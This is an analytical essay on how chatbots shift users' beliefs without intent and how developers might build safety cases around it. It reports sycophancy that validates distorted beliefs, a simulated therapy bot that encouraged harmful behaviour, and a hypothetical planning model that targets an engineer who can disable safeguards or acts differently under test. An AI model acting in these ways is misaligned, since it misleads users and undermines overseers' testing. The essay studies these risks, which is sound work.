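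Most people didn't notice the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already shared the opinion it favored and 30% of those who disagreed with it. Jakesch and colleagues call this influence "latent persuasion", and point out that a model's output may favor some opinions even if nobody designed it to.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who used a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the side it favoured than people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggested text, and it was larger than the effect of reading the same arguments as a list.

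The other experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's slant, and the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither made a difference, as Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

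These experiments show that a fixed slant can steer people who don't notice it, but not that ordinary assistants have slants this strong. Jakesch and colleagues had to counteract the model's tendency to agree with users. When they gave the instruction only once, at the start, the model agreed with participants who argued firmly for the other side, which would have reinforced those participants' views instead of changing them, so they repeated the instruction throughout the text.

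### Chatbots with a political slant

Slanted chatbots can also move people against their own party's position. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a chatbot instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows how each service's share changed when the chatbot opposed the participant's party.

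| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot (points) | Republicans with a liberal chatbot (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's slant, but only four differed significantly from the changes seen with a neutral chatbot. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

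In another task, about obscure policies, the neutral chatbot unexpectedly moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on policies that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, though nobody had asked it to. It may simply have given people good information about policies they hadn't heard of, so this is not clear evidence of a slant, but it is an example of unplanned influence in a particular direction.

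Ordinary language models have political leanings. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had models answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters. All of the models they could place were on the Democratic side. They also compared three models with their versions from before they were trained to follow instructions. The earlier versions were mostly near the political centre, and the later ones were close to the average strong Democrat. The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot can therefore give it a political leaning, whether or not the developer wants one.

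Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,523 people to test whether this leaning shifts users' views. For each of four topics, they picked the models that leaned furthest left and furthest right. Some participants talked for three minutes to a model instructed to argue its side, and others to a model that only had to stay on topic and behave naturally.

The best available test of an unplanned political slant found no meaningful effect. Instructing the model to argue made a difference of 10.6 percentage points. Without those instructions, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. The participants never told the model their own position beforehand, so the model is unlikely to have hidden an effect by agreeing with them.

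Aldahoul and colleagues leave open whether a smaller shift could add up over many conversations. For now, there is good evidence that a strong slant steers people and that ordinary models have slants, but not that those slants are strong enough to do so.

### Would dependence make people easier to manipulate later?

Opinions about vaccines can move either way, but reliance on a chatbot concerns a developer only if it increases. In the three-week experiment with agreeable chatbots, people became relatively more inclined to seek advice from AI. In the four-week experiment with affectionate chatbots, they became more inclined to think AI is conscious. Neither change depended on users sharing political opinions.

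According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, participants in the experiments by Cheng and others also trusted sycophantic replies more and often described the models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the replies only echoed the user. People will also defer to a system they have no bond with. In the experiment with groups of faces, Glickman and Sharot found that participants switched to the AI system's answer in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with them.

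If a chatbot made millions of people reliant on it without planning to, a company, a government or a more capable model could then use that reliance to promote a particular view. It would not need to spend months winning people's trust, because the chatbot's disposition would already have won it.

No published experiment appears to have made people dependent on a chatbot and then tested whether a deliberate persuader moved them further, so the claim that this would work is a conjecture. The closest evidence is against it, since people in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues who trusted language models more were not significantly easier to persuade. But the researchers measured that trust rather than creating it, and a general opinion of language models is different from attachment to one chatbot after months of conversation.

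Dependence could help a later persuader even if it did not make people easier to persuade, because heavy users give that persuader more chances to influence them. This advantage is more certain than a rise in susceptibility, but it is also more ordinary, since any popular newspaper or television channel has it.

### How can scattering people do harm?

Even perfectly balanced reinforcement can change what a population does. For example, 1,000 people might each be 80% sure that a vaccine is safe, and willing to get it as long as they are more than 50% sure. In the model where the average belief never moves, long conversations with an agreeable chatbot would leave about 800 of them certain that it is safe and 200 certain that it is dangerous. Those 200 would now refuse the vaccine, and the added certainty of the other 800 would not offset this because they were already going to get it.

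Real users also hear from doctors and relatives, so the numbers are far too high to use as a forecast. They show that influence can have a net effect on outcomes even when its effects on people's beliefs cancel out.

Reinforcement can also push people toward the same beliefs, rather than in different directions, if developers train a model on what its users say. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to everybody, and then learns them again from people who now hold them more firmly. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade.

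In their mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate an unknown quantity and makes a new, imperfect measurement at each step. The language model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the language model's belief a weight λ₂. With *N* − 1 users, the outcome depends on whether

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Everyone eventually arrives at the truth if the product is 1 or less, but they are certain not to if it is more than 1. With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 bring the product above 1.

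The cause is double counting, since the model's view already includes each user's own. Each time beliefs complete the loop, confidence in them is multiplied by the product above. If that product is 1.1, confidence grows roughly 14,000-fold over a hundred loops, while each person's own evidence grows only about a hundredfold. Chance errors from the first few steps therefore outweigh everything people observe later. Qiu and colleagues add that a huge population would not automatically cross the threshold, because trust tends to fall as groups grow.

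They also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority. The simulated people didn't know that the authority took its opinions from the group. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, views that started out diverse converged near one end of the scale, though nobody had chosen which end.

The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the heaviest users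 individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

What people write to a chatbot also differs from what they believe. A new version might be better at programming and attract different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. Lock-in through chatbots is a coherent possibility, but nobody has observed it so far.

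### An illustration of scale

Small shifts in an average can produce large changes at the extremes. As an illustration rather than a prediction, suppose that the opinions of 100 million people follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that people act on an opinion only if they are more than two standard deviations from the original average. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Jakesch and colleagues measured, raises the share above the upper threshold from 2.3% to 3.6%, which is about 1.3 million more people.

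| 100 million people | Above the upper threshold (millions) | Below the lower threshold (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Same average, opinions spread 10% wider | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Scattering, shown in the last row, adds nearly as many people at the upper end as steering does. It also adds that same number at the lower end, where steering reduces the total. A planner who wanted more people on one side would therefore prefer steering, but people who worry about extremists of every kind might have more reason to fear scattering.

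The 1.3 million figure is meaningful only if the effect persists. If only 14% of it remained, as in the ten-month follow-up of political persuasion, the extra number would fall to about 155,000. Daily use might keep renewing the effect, but nobody has measured this for slanted assistants.

The effect must also be uniform, or at least reach people near the threshold. It may not. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the conservative chatbot did not make Republicans significantly more favourable to conservative policies, probably because they already supported them. If people with strong opinions barely move, average opinion can shift without pushing many more people past the threshold. The effect may also differ between communities. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of assistants that become more soothing in political conversations. This might reduce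 anger about policing most in communities whose anger the training data had labelled abusive, while leaving anger about taxes much as it was. Chatbots with different slants could also cancel out one another's effects.

Finally, the opinion must affect what people do. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, people whose chatbot favoured duty-based ethics moved towards that outlook, which in turn made them more negative about every policy the researchers asked about. A chatbot that judged actions by their consequences also changed people's moral outlook, but this had no significant effect on their attitudes to policies or how they intended to vote. Even in the first case, the researchers measured intentions rather than votes.

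### What could a planner do that a disposition cannot?

A planner has five abilities that a disposition lacks. How much each one matters depends on the harm.

| Planner | Disposition | When the difference matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its targets | Affects whoever uses the chatbot | A few particular people must act |
| Changes its method when one fails | Carries on, even if it backfires | The target resists |
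| Times its pushes | Pushes at every conversation | Contact is rare or the deadline is fixed |
| Hides from users and testers | Hides from neither on purpose | Somebody is looking for the influence |
| Stops once it has succeeded | Continues regardless | Further pushing would expose it or undo the result |

A disposition can lead a chatbot to treat susceptible users differently, which can look like choosing targets. The simulated therapy chatbot trained on user feedback learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who rewarded it. But a disposition gives a chatbot no way to single out people who would be useful for some further purpose, such as the one engineer who can switch off a safeguard.

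A model that doesn't adapt its slant to the listener can push some people the opposite way. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), American voters discussed the presidential candidates with a language model. Of 312 Donald Trump supporters, 58 moved away from him, by 16 points on average, but 15 moved towards him, by about 10. Some of those 15 complained that the AI sounded like a Democrat. Someone planning to persuade them could have noticed their irritation and tried another approach, but a model with a fixed slant would have kept irritating them.

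Hiding a bias also helps a model persuade people, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model talked people out of misconceptions. A strong warning that it was biased against their party reduced its effect by only 28%, and a milder one by 23%. An unplanned slant gets much of the same benefit, because users of the slanted writing assistants rarely noticed it. Testers can find an unplanned slant by asking the right questions, as Aldahoul and colleagues did with dozens of models, but a model that planned its influence might behave differently if it recognised the test.

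Timing probably matters least for people who talk to a chatbot every day. A planner with one chance to reach a voter would wait until just before the election, because the effect fades. A chatbot's disposition is present in every conversation, so daily users will also encounter it just before the vote.

### Which harms remain within reach?

Harms spread over many people require none of these five abilities. They include false certainty, broken relationships, growing reliance on chatbots and a wider spread of extreme opinions. A model with a strong enough slant and enough users could even tip a close election without having picked the winner. Whether such harms amount to a catastrophe depends on their size, which no experiment has established. The vaccine example shows how they could lead to deaths if the conditions held.

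Unplanned influence can matter even if it affects only one person, provided she has power. A general or a minister who discusses a reckless plan with an agreeable chatbot every night may become surer of it. The chatbot does not need to select her or give her the idea, because she already has the plan and the means to carry it out. Its agreement serves her goal, so the objection that agreement serves nobody's goal does not hold in this case.

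Harms that depend on a particular sequence of actions are much harder to cause without a plan. To talk a stranger into handing over a password, recruit several people whose tasks must fit together, or gain an official's trust in order to ask for a favour later, someone has to keep track of a goal and change course when a step fails. A flattering chatbot might produce one of these results by luck, but not reliably.

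## Can a safety case still rely on a model's inability to plan over weeks?

A developer can still use a model's inability to plan over weeks in a safety case, but only to rule out harms that require such planning, for example steering an official towards a particular decision. This inability doesn't rule out harm that an agreeable chatbot does to its users in ordinary conversation. To cover that harm, the developer needs a separate claim, and evidence about people as well as the model.

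### Two claims in place of one

The original argument went from "this model cannot keep to a goal for weeks" to "this model cannot change someone's beliefs over weeks". A planning limit supports only a narrower conclusion, which we can call the planning claim:

*In its stated use, the model cannot choose a belief or an action, steer a particular person towards it over many sessions, and change its approach when a step fails.*

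A developer could support the claim that a model can't plan over weeks by showing that it still fails the twenty-session task with a simulated user after fine-tuning. But the claim covers only plans that the model itself would have to maintain. A political campaign could write the model a new instruction every week, and the model would need to follow each one for only an evening.

The missing claim concerns ordinary use:

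*After a stated period of normal use, people who used this model differ from similar people who did not by no more than a stated amount.*

To make this testable, the developer has to specify who the users are, how long they use the model, which belief or habit matters, what the comparison is and how large a difference is acceptable. One version might compare adults who talk to the chatbot every day for three months with users of a chatbot that presents several perspectives, and allow the two groups' confidence in their own side of a personal dispute to differ by at most 0.05 standard deviations. Choosing the comparison involves a value judgement, as deciding which shifts were safe did for recommender systems.

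A limit on the average shift is not enough, because a chatbot that agrees with its users can make them surer in opposite directions without moving the average. The claim also needs limits on how far apart people's opinions move and on how many people come to serious harm. A limit as low as 0.05 on the average shift is reasonable, because in the earlier illustration with 100 million people, a shift of that size would put about 280,000 more of them above the upper threshold.

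### Why failing a planning test is weak evidence about ordinary use

Suppose a red team gives the twenty-session task to a very sycophantic model. The simulated user starts out sure that her brother is honest, and the model has to convince her that he cheated her. She defends him in the first session, and the model agrees with her. It still agrees with her in the twentieth, so it fails the task, and the developer records the failure as evidence of safety. But the model failed because it tends to agree with users, and that tendency could make the ordinary-use claim false.

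Jakesch and colleagues had this problem when their writing assistant agreed with some of the people it was supposed to influence. Fine-tuning the model on the task should remove some of this agreeableness and make the test of planning fairer. But the developer then releases the original model, which still tends to agree with users.

A model might also fail the planning claim but meet the ordinary-use claim, if it could run a campaign for weeks but in ordinary use gave candid answers that left people's beliefs no worse than before. A good result on ordinary use doesn't make the planning claim unnecessary, because a model that plans might behave well during a trial, or influence a few people whose change wouldn't show up in an average.

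### Short tests and simulated users

The easiest test to run gives the model single messages or one conversation and scores its replies. A developer can repeat it for every new version, and it can show whether a tendency exists. But the rate of sycophantic replies doesn't measure whether a person changes, and it depends on conditions that short tests leave out. According to *Truth Decay* (2025), methods for limiting sycophancy are less effective in conversations with several steps. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgement and debate. They found that information about the user changes how independent a model's answers are, and that the effect depends on the model's role. A test without user history could therefore overestimate or underestimate sycophancy.

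Other short tests also measure the person. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design that records people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to an AI model with explicit steering, one with non-explicit steering or a comparison without AI, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. It separates whether manipulation works (efficacy) from how readily the model attempts it (propensity). This distinction is useful for a safety case because a planning limit concerns only what a model can do. A test of ordinary use would also need a group with an unsteered model, and it would need to run for more than one session.

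A developer could simulate a thousand month-long series of chats overnight, giving each simulated user a different starting belief and recording how the chatbot's replies change between the first day and the thirtieth. This is good evidence about the chatbot, but how the user's beliefs change depends on the rule the programmer wrote. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, for example, the risk of false certainty depended heavily on whether the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering her. Simulated users can show which of two chatbots is worse and reveal a failure before release, but they can't establish a limit on the effect on real people.

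### How many people would a trial need?

Randomised trials lasting weeks test the ordinary-use claim most directly. Researchers usually choose the number of participants so that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size (its power), and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect if there is none. With two groups of equal size, the number of people per group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

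Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect to detect (*d*) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.15 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |

After three weeks, the largest differences Ibrahim and colleagues found between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots were about 0.2, close to the smallest a trial of that size could reliably detect. For intellectual humility, the difference was 0.01. If the four groups were equal, with about 340 people each, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of roughly 0.15. The result makes a large effect on humility unlikely, but a developer could not cite it to show that the true effect is below 0.05.

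A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. To show that any difference is small, researchers can use an equivalence test, in which they set a limit in advance and check whether the whole range of plausible values falls inside it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used one to test whether labelling a persuasive chatbot as AI made it less persuasive. The label changed the shift in people's attitudes by an estimated 0.06 points out of 100, with a plausible range from −1.97 to 2.08. That range was well inside their limit of 3.7 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, so they could conclude that any effect was small. An equivalence test with a limit of 0.05 standard deviations would need about 6,850 people per group, even if the true effect were zero.

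Measuring people's beliefs before the trial reduces the number of participants needed. If answers before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, researchers can adjust for the earlier answers and recruit about half as many people. Without this adjustment, a two-group trial that could detect an effect size of 0.05 would need about 12,600 participants, six times as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited for their four-week experiment. That would be expensive but feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Time is a bigger problem, because a developer may replace the model before a three-month trial ends.

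Detecting rare harms requires still larger trials. If none of 6,300 users developed a delusion, then by a standard rule of thumb the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 6,300. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean about 48,000 people developing one. Monitoring real use is better suited to finding these harms.

### What did Anthropic find in real conversations?

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The Anthropic-led team looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a user's beliefs become inaccurate or that her judgements or actions stop reflecting her own values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential to distort someone's view of reality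 if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion.

A smaller model removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. Over 95% of the time, its ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale.

| What the ratings show | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
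| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in software development | Under 1% |

The chatbot most often risked distorting a user's view of reality by validating what they already believed, and rarely by inventing something outright. The belief was most often about what another person thought or intended, as in the woman's quarrel with her brother. Usually the user asked for validation, received it and built on it. In most of the groups of conversations that the researchers examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

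Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion. They consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, because they could count a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. They would not have counted someone who sent a message drafted by the chatbot and regretted it a week later.

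The main limitation for the ordinary-use claim is that the study counts conversations, not people. The 0.076% comes to about 1,140 conversations, which could belong to 1,140 people who had one each or to 38 people who had thirty each. Cumulative influence would be a much greater concern in the second case. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from following anyone across conversations. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what these users would have believed without Claude.

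Monitoring can reveal changes over time, but their causes may stay unclear. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share also rose within riskier topics, so a shift towards those topics does not fully explain the increase. Newer versions of Claude may have contributed, but so may changes in who left ratings or how freely people talked about their troubles.

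### Can warnings protect users?

Warnings work fairly well against a chatbot that is trying to persuade. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The label gave them almost no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, and moved by only 6.3 points.

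Less specific warnings can have a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them roughly halved political persuasion, without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also reports that exposing a model's manipulative tactics reduced the shift in beliefs. It made people see the model as much less ethical and, to a lesser extent, less competent.

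Because an agreeable chatbot has no hidden instruction to reveal, a company can only warn users that it tends to agree with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such warnings help. They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

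The plain AI label had no measurable effect. Both stronger warnings made the chatbot seem less objective, by 0.11 standard deviations, and made people trust it less and feel less inclined to return to it. But people felt just as understood by it, and the warnings did not significantly change how strongly they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

The paper's title slightly overstates these results. The safest conclusion is that any protection was small. The researchers recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15, the smallest they considered meaningful. For participants' belief that they were in the right, the data are still consistent with a reduction of up to 0.19 or 0.20 with the stronger warnings. Everyone also talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't measure what share of its influence a label removed.

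In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, warned users learned to discount the chatbot's replies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest one explanation: real people may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it is happening to them. People also have less reason to look for flaws in a reply that agrees with them than in one that argues against them.

### Can developers change the chatbot instead?

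Training a model to be less sycophantic avoids relying on the user's vigilance. Some models already score close to zero on short tests of sycophancy. According to a November 2025 report listed on LessWrong's *Sycophancy* page, consistency training helps limit sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This method trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the message contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion.

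General training for good behaviour may not be enough to prevent disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and picked the ones scored highest by a standard reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection barely changed how often the replies were disempowering. To make them less common, a developer would probably have to reward the alternative specifically, for example by favouring replies that help the user work out her own view.

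Such replies may be less popular. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their values on Claude's advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared several chatbot personas. People rated an objective persona 3.66 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They changed their opinions about equally often with every persona, but with the objective one they moved further towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion than with the standard chatbot.

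Developers could let users choose a chatbot's style, but that may not reduce its influence much, since 54.6% of participants in one trial chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Offering a choice is fairer to people who want candour, though it might give the least help to people who most need candour.

### How do laws and company frameworks treat influence without intent?

The EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems does not always require intent. Article 5 covers systems "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted in AI Law Decoded's *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if the distortion occurs "without the intent of the provider or deployer". According to the newsletter, a company can't defend itself by saying it didn't mean to distort behaviour.

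That is true of the effect, but the ban applies only if a system also meets all its other conditions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, these include that the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that the distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar list and adds that the practice must cause harm or be reasonably likely to.

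Steady agreement is not subliminal in any obvious sense, because the user can read every word of it. It is less clear whether a trained tendency can be "purposefully" manipulative. A company that rewarded its chatbot for keeping users would be easier to accuse of this than one whose chatbot became agreeable by accident. The article also concerns decisions, so if a woman only became surer that her brother had cheated her, it would probably not apply until she acted on that belief.

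Article 50 of the Act has required companies since 2 August 2026 to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. Ibrahim and colleagues point to bills on companion chatbots in California and New York, and note that recent proposals on the social use of AI focus on this kind of disclosure. Disclosure had no detectable effect in either of the experiments on labels.

Company frameworks can also miss unplanned influence if they treat manipulation only as misuse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so cause severe harm. This threshold doesn't require the model to plan. But the framework places it under misuse, which it defines as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model to cause harm, and an agreeable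 chatbot can mislead its users without a threat actor being involved.

Unplanned influence on people's beliefs doesn't fit under misalignment either. There, Google checks for stealth and awareness of surroundings, the abilities a model would need to undermine human control. Google may accept a model under misalignment because it is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. For manipulation, Google accepts any model below the threshold because it should lack the necessary capabilities, which is an inability argument. According to the framework, Google handles other risks elsewhere, and research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

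### Is this an ordinary product harm?

A developer could reply that none of this belongs in a safety case about catastrophe. Cars, medicines and social media harm some users, and societies deal with those harms through product testing, lawsuits and recalls. A flattering chatbot does not hide from its developer or resist correction, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. A safety case that covered every bad effect of a product would also be too long for anyone to check the parts about catastrophe.

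Some critics of sycophancy propose remedies of this kind. Georgetown Law (2025) suggests using recall procedures from other industries if a chatbot's maker can't stop dangerous sycophancy. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm" and propose audits to test a model's behaviour before release.

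The defence is persuasive for most of the harms measured so far, which are small or rare, but less persuasive in calling them visible. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, and satisfied users don't complain. In the GPT-4o case, the flattery was extreme enough for people to recognise. Anthropic's researchers found the gradual increase in their own data by building a measure for it and applying it to the past year's data.

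Correcting the chatbot also doesn't undo its effects on the person. An update can quickly stop the chatbot from agreeing with the woman, but by then she may have stopped speaking to her brother, and he may not want to hear from her.

A developer who leaves unplanned influence out of a catastrophe case therefore needs to argue that the harm is too small or that someone else is dealing with it. Showing that the model cannot plan is not enough. Nor can the developer argue that the harm is too small when a single user could cause the catastrophe, like a general who discusses a reckless plan with the chatbot every night. A company might reasonably leave its consumer app to product regulators and still have to make the ordinary-use claim for the version it sells to a defence ministry.
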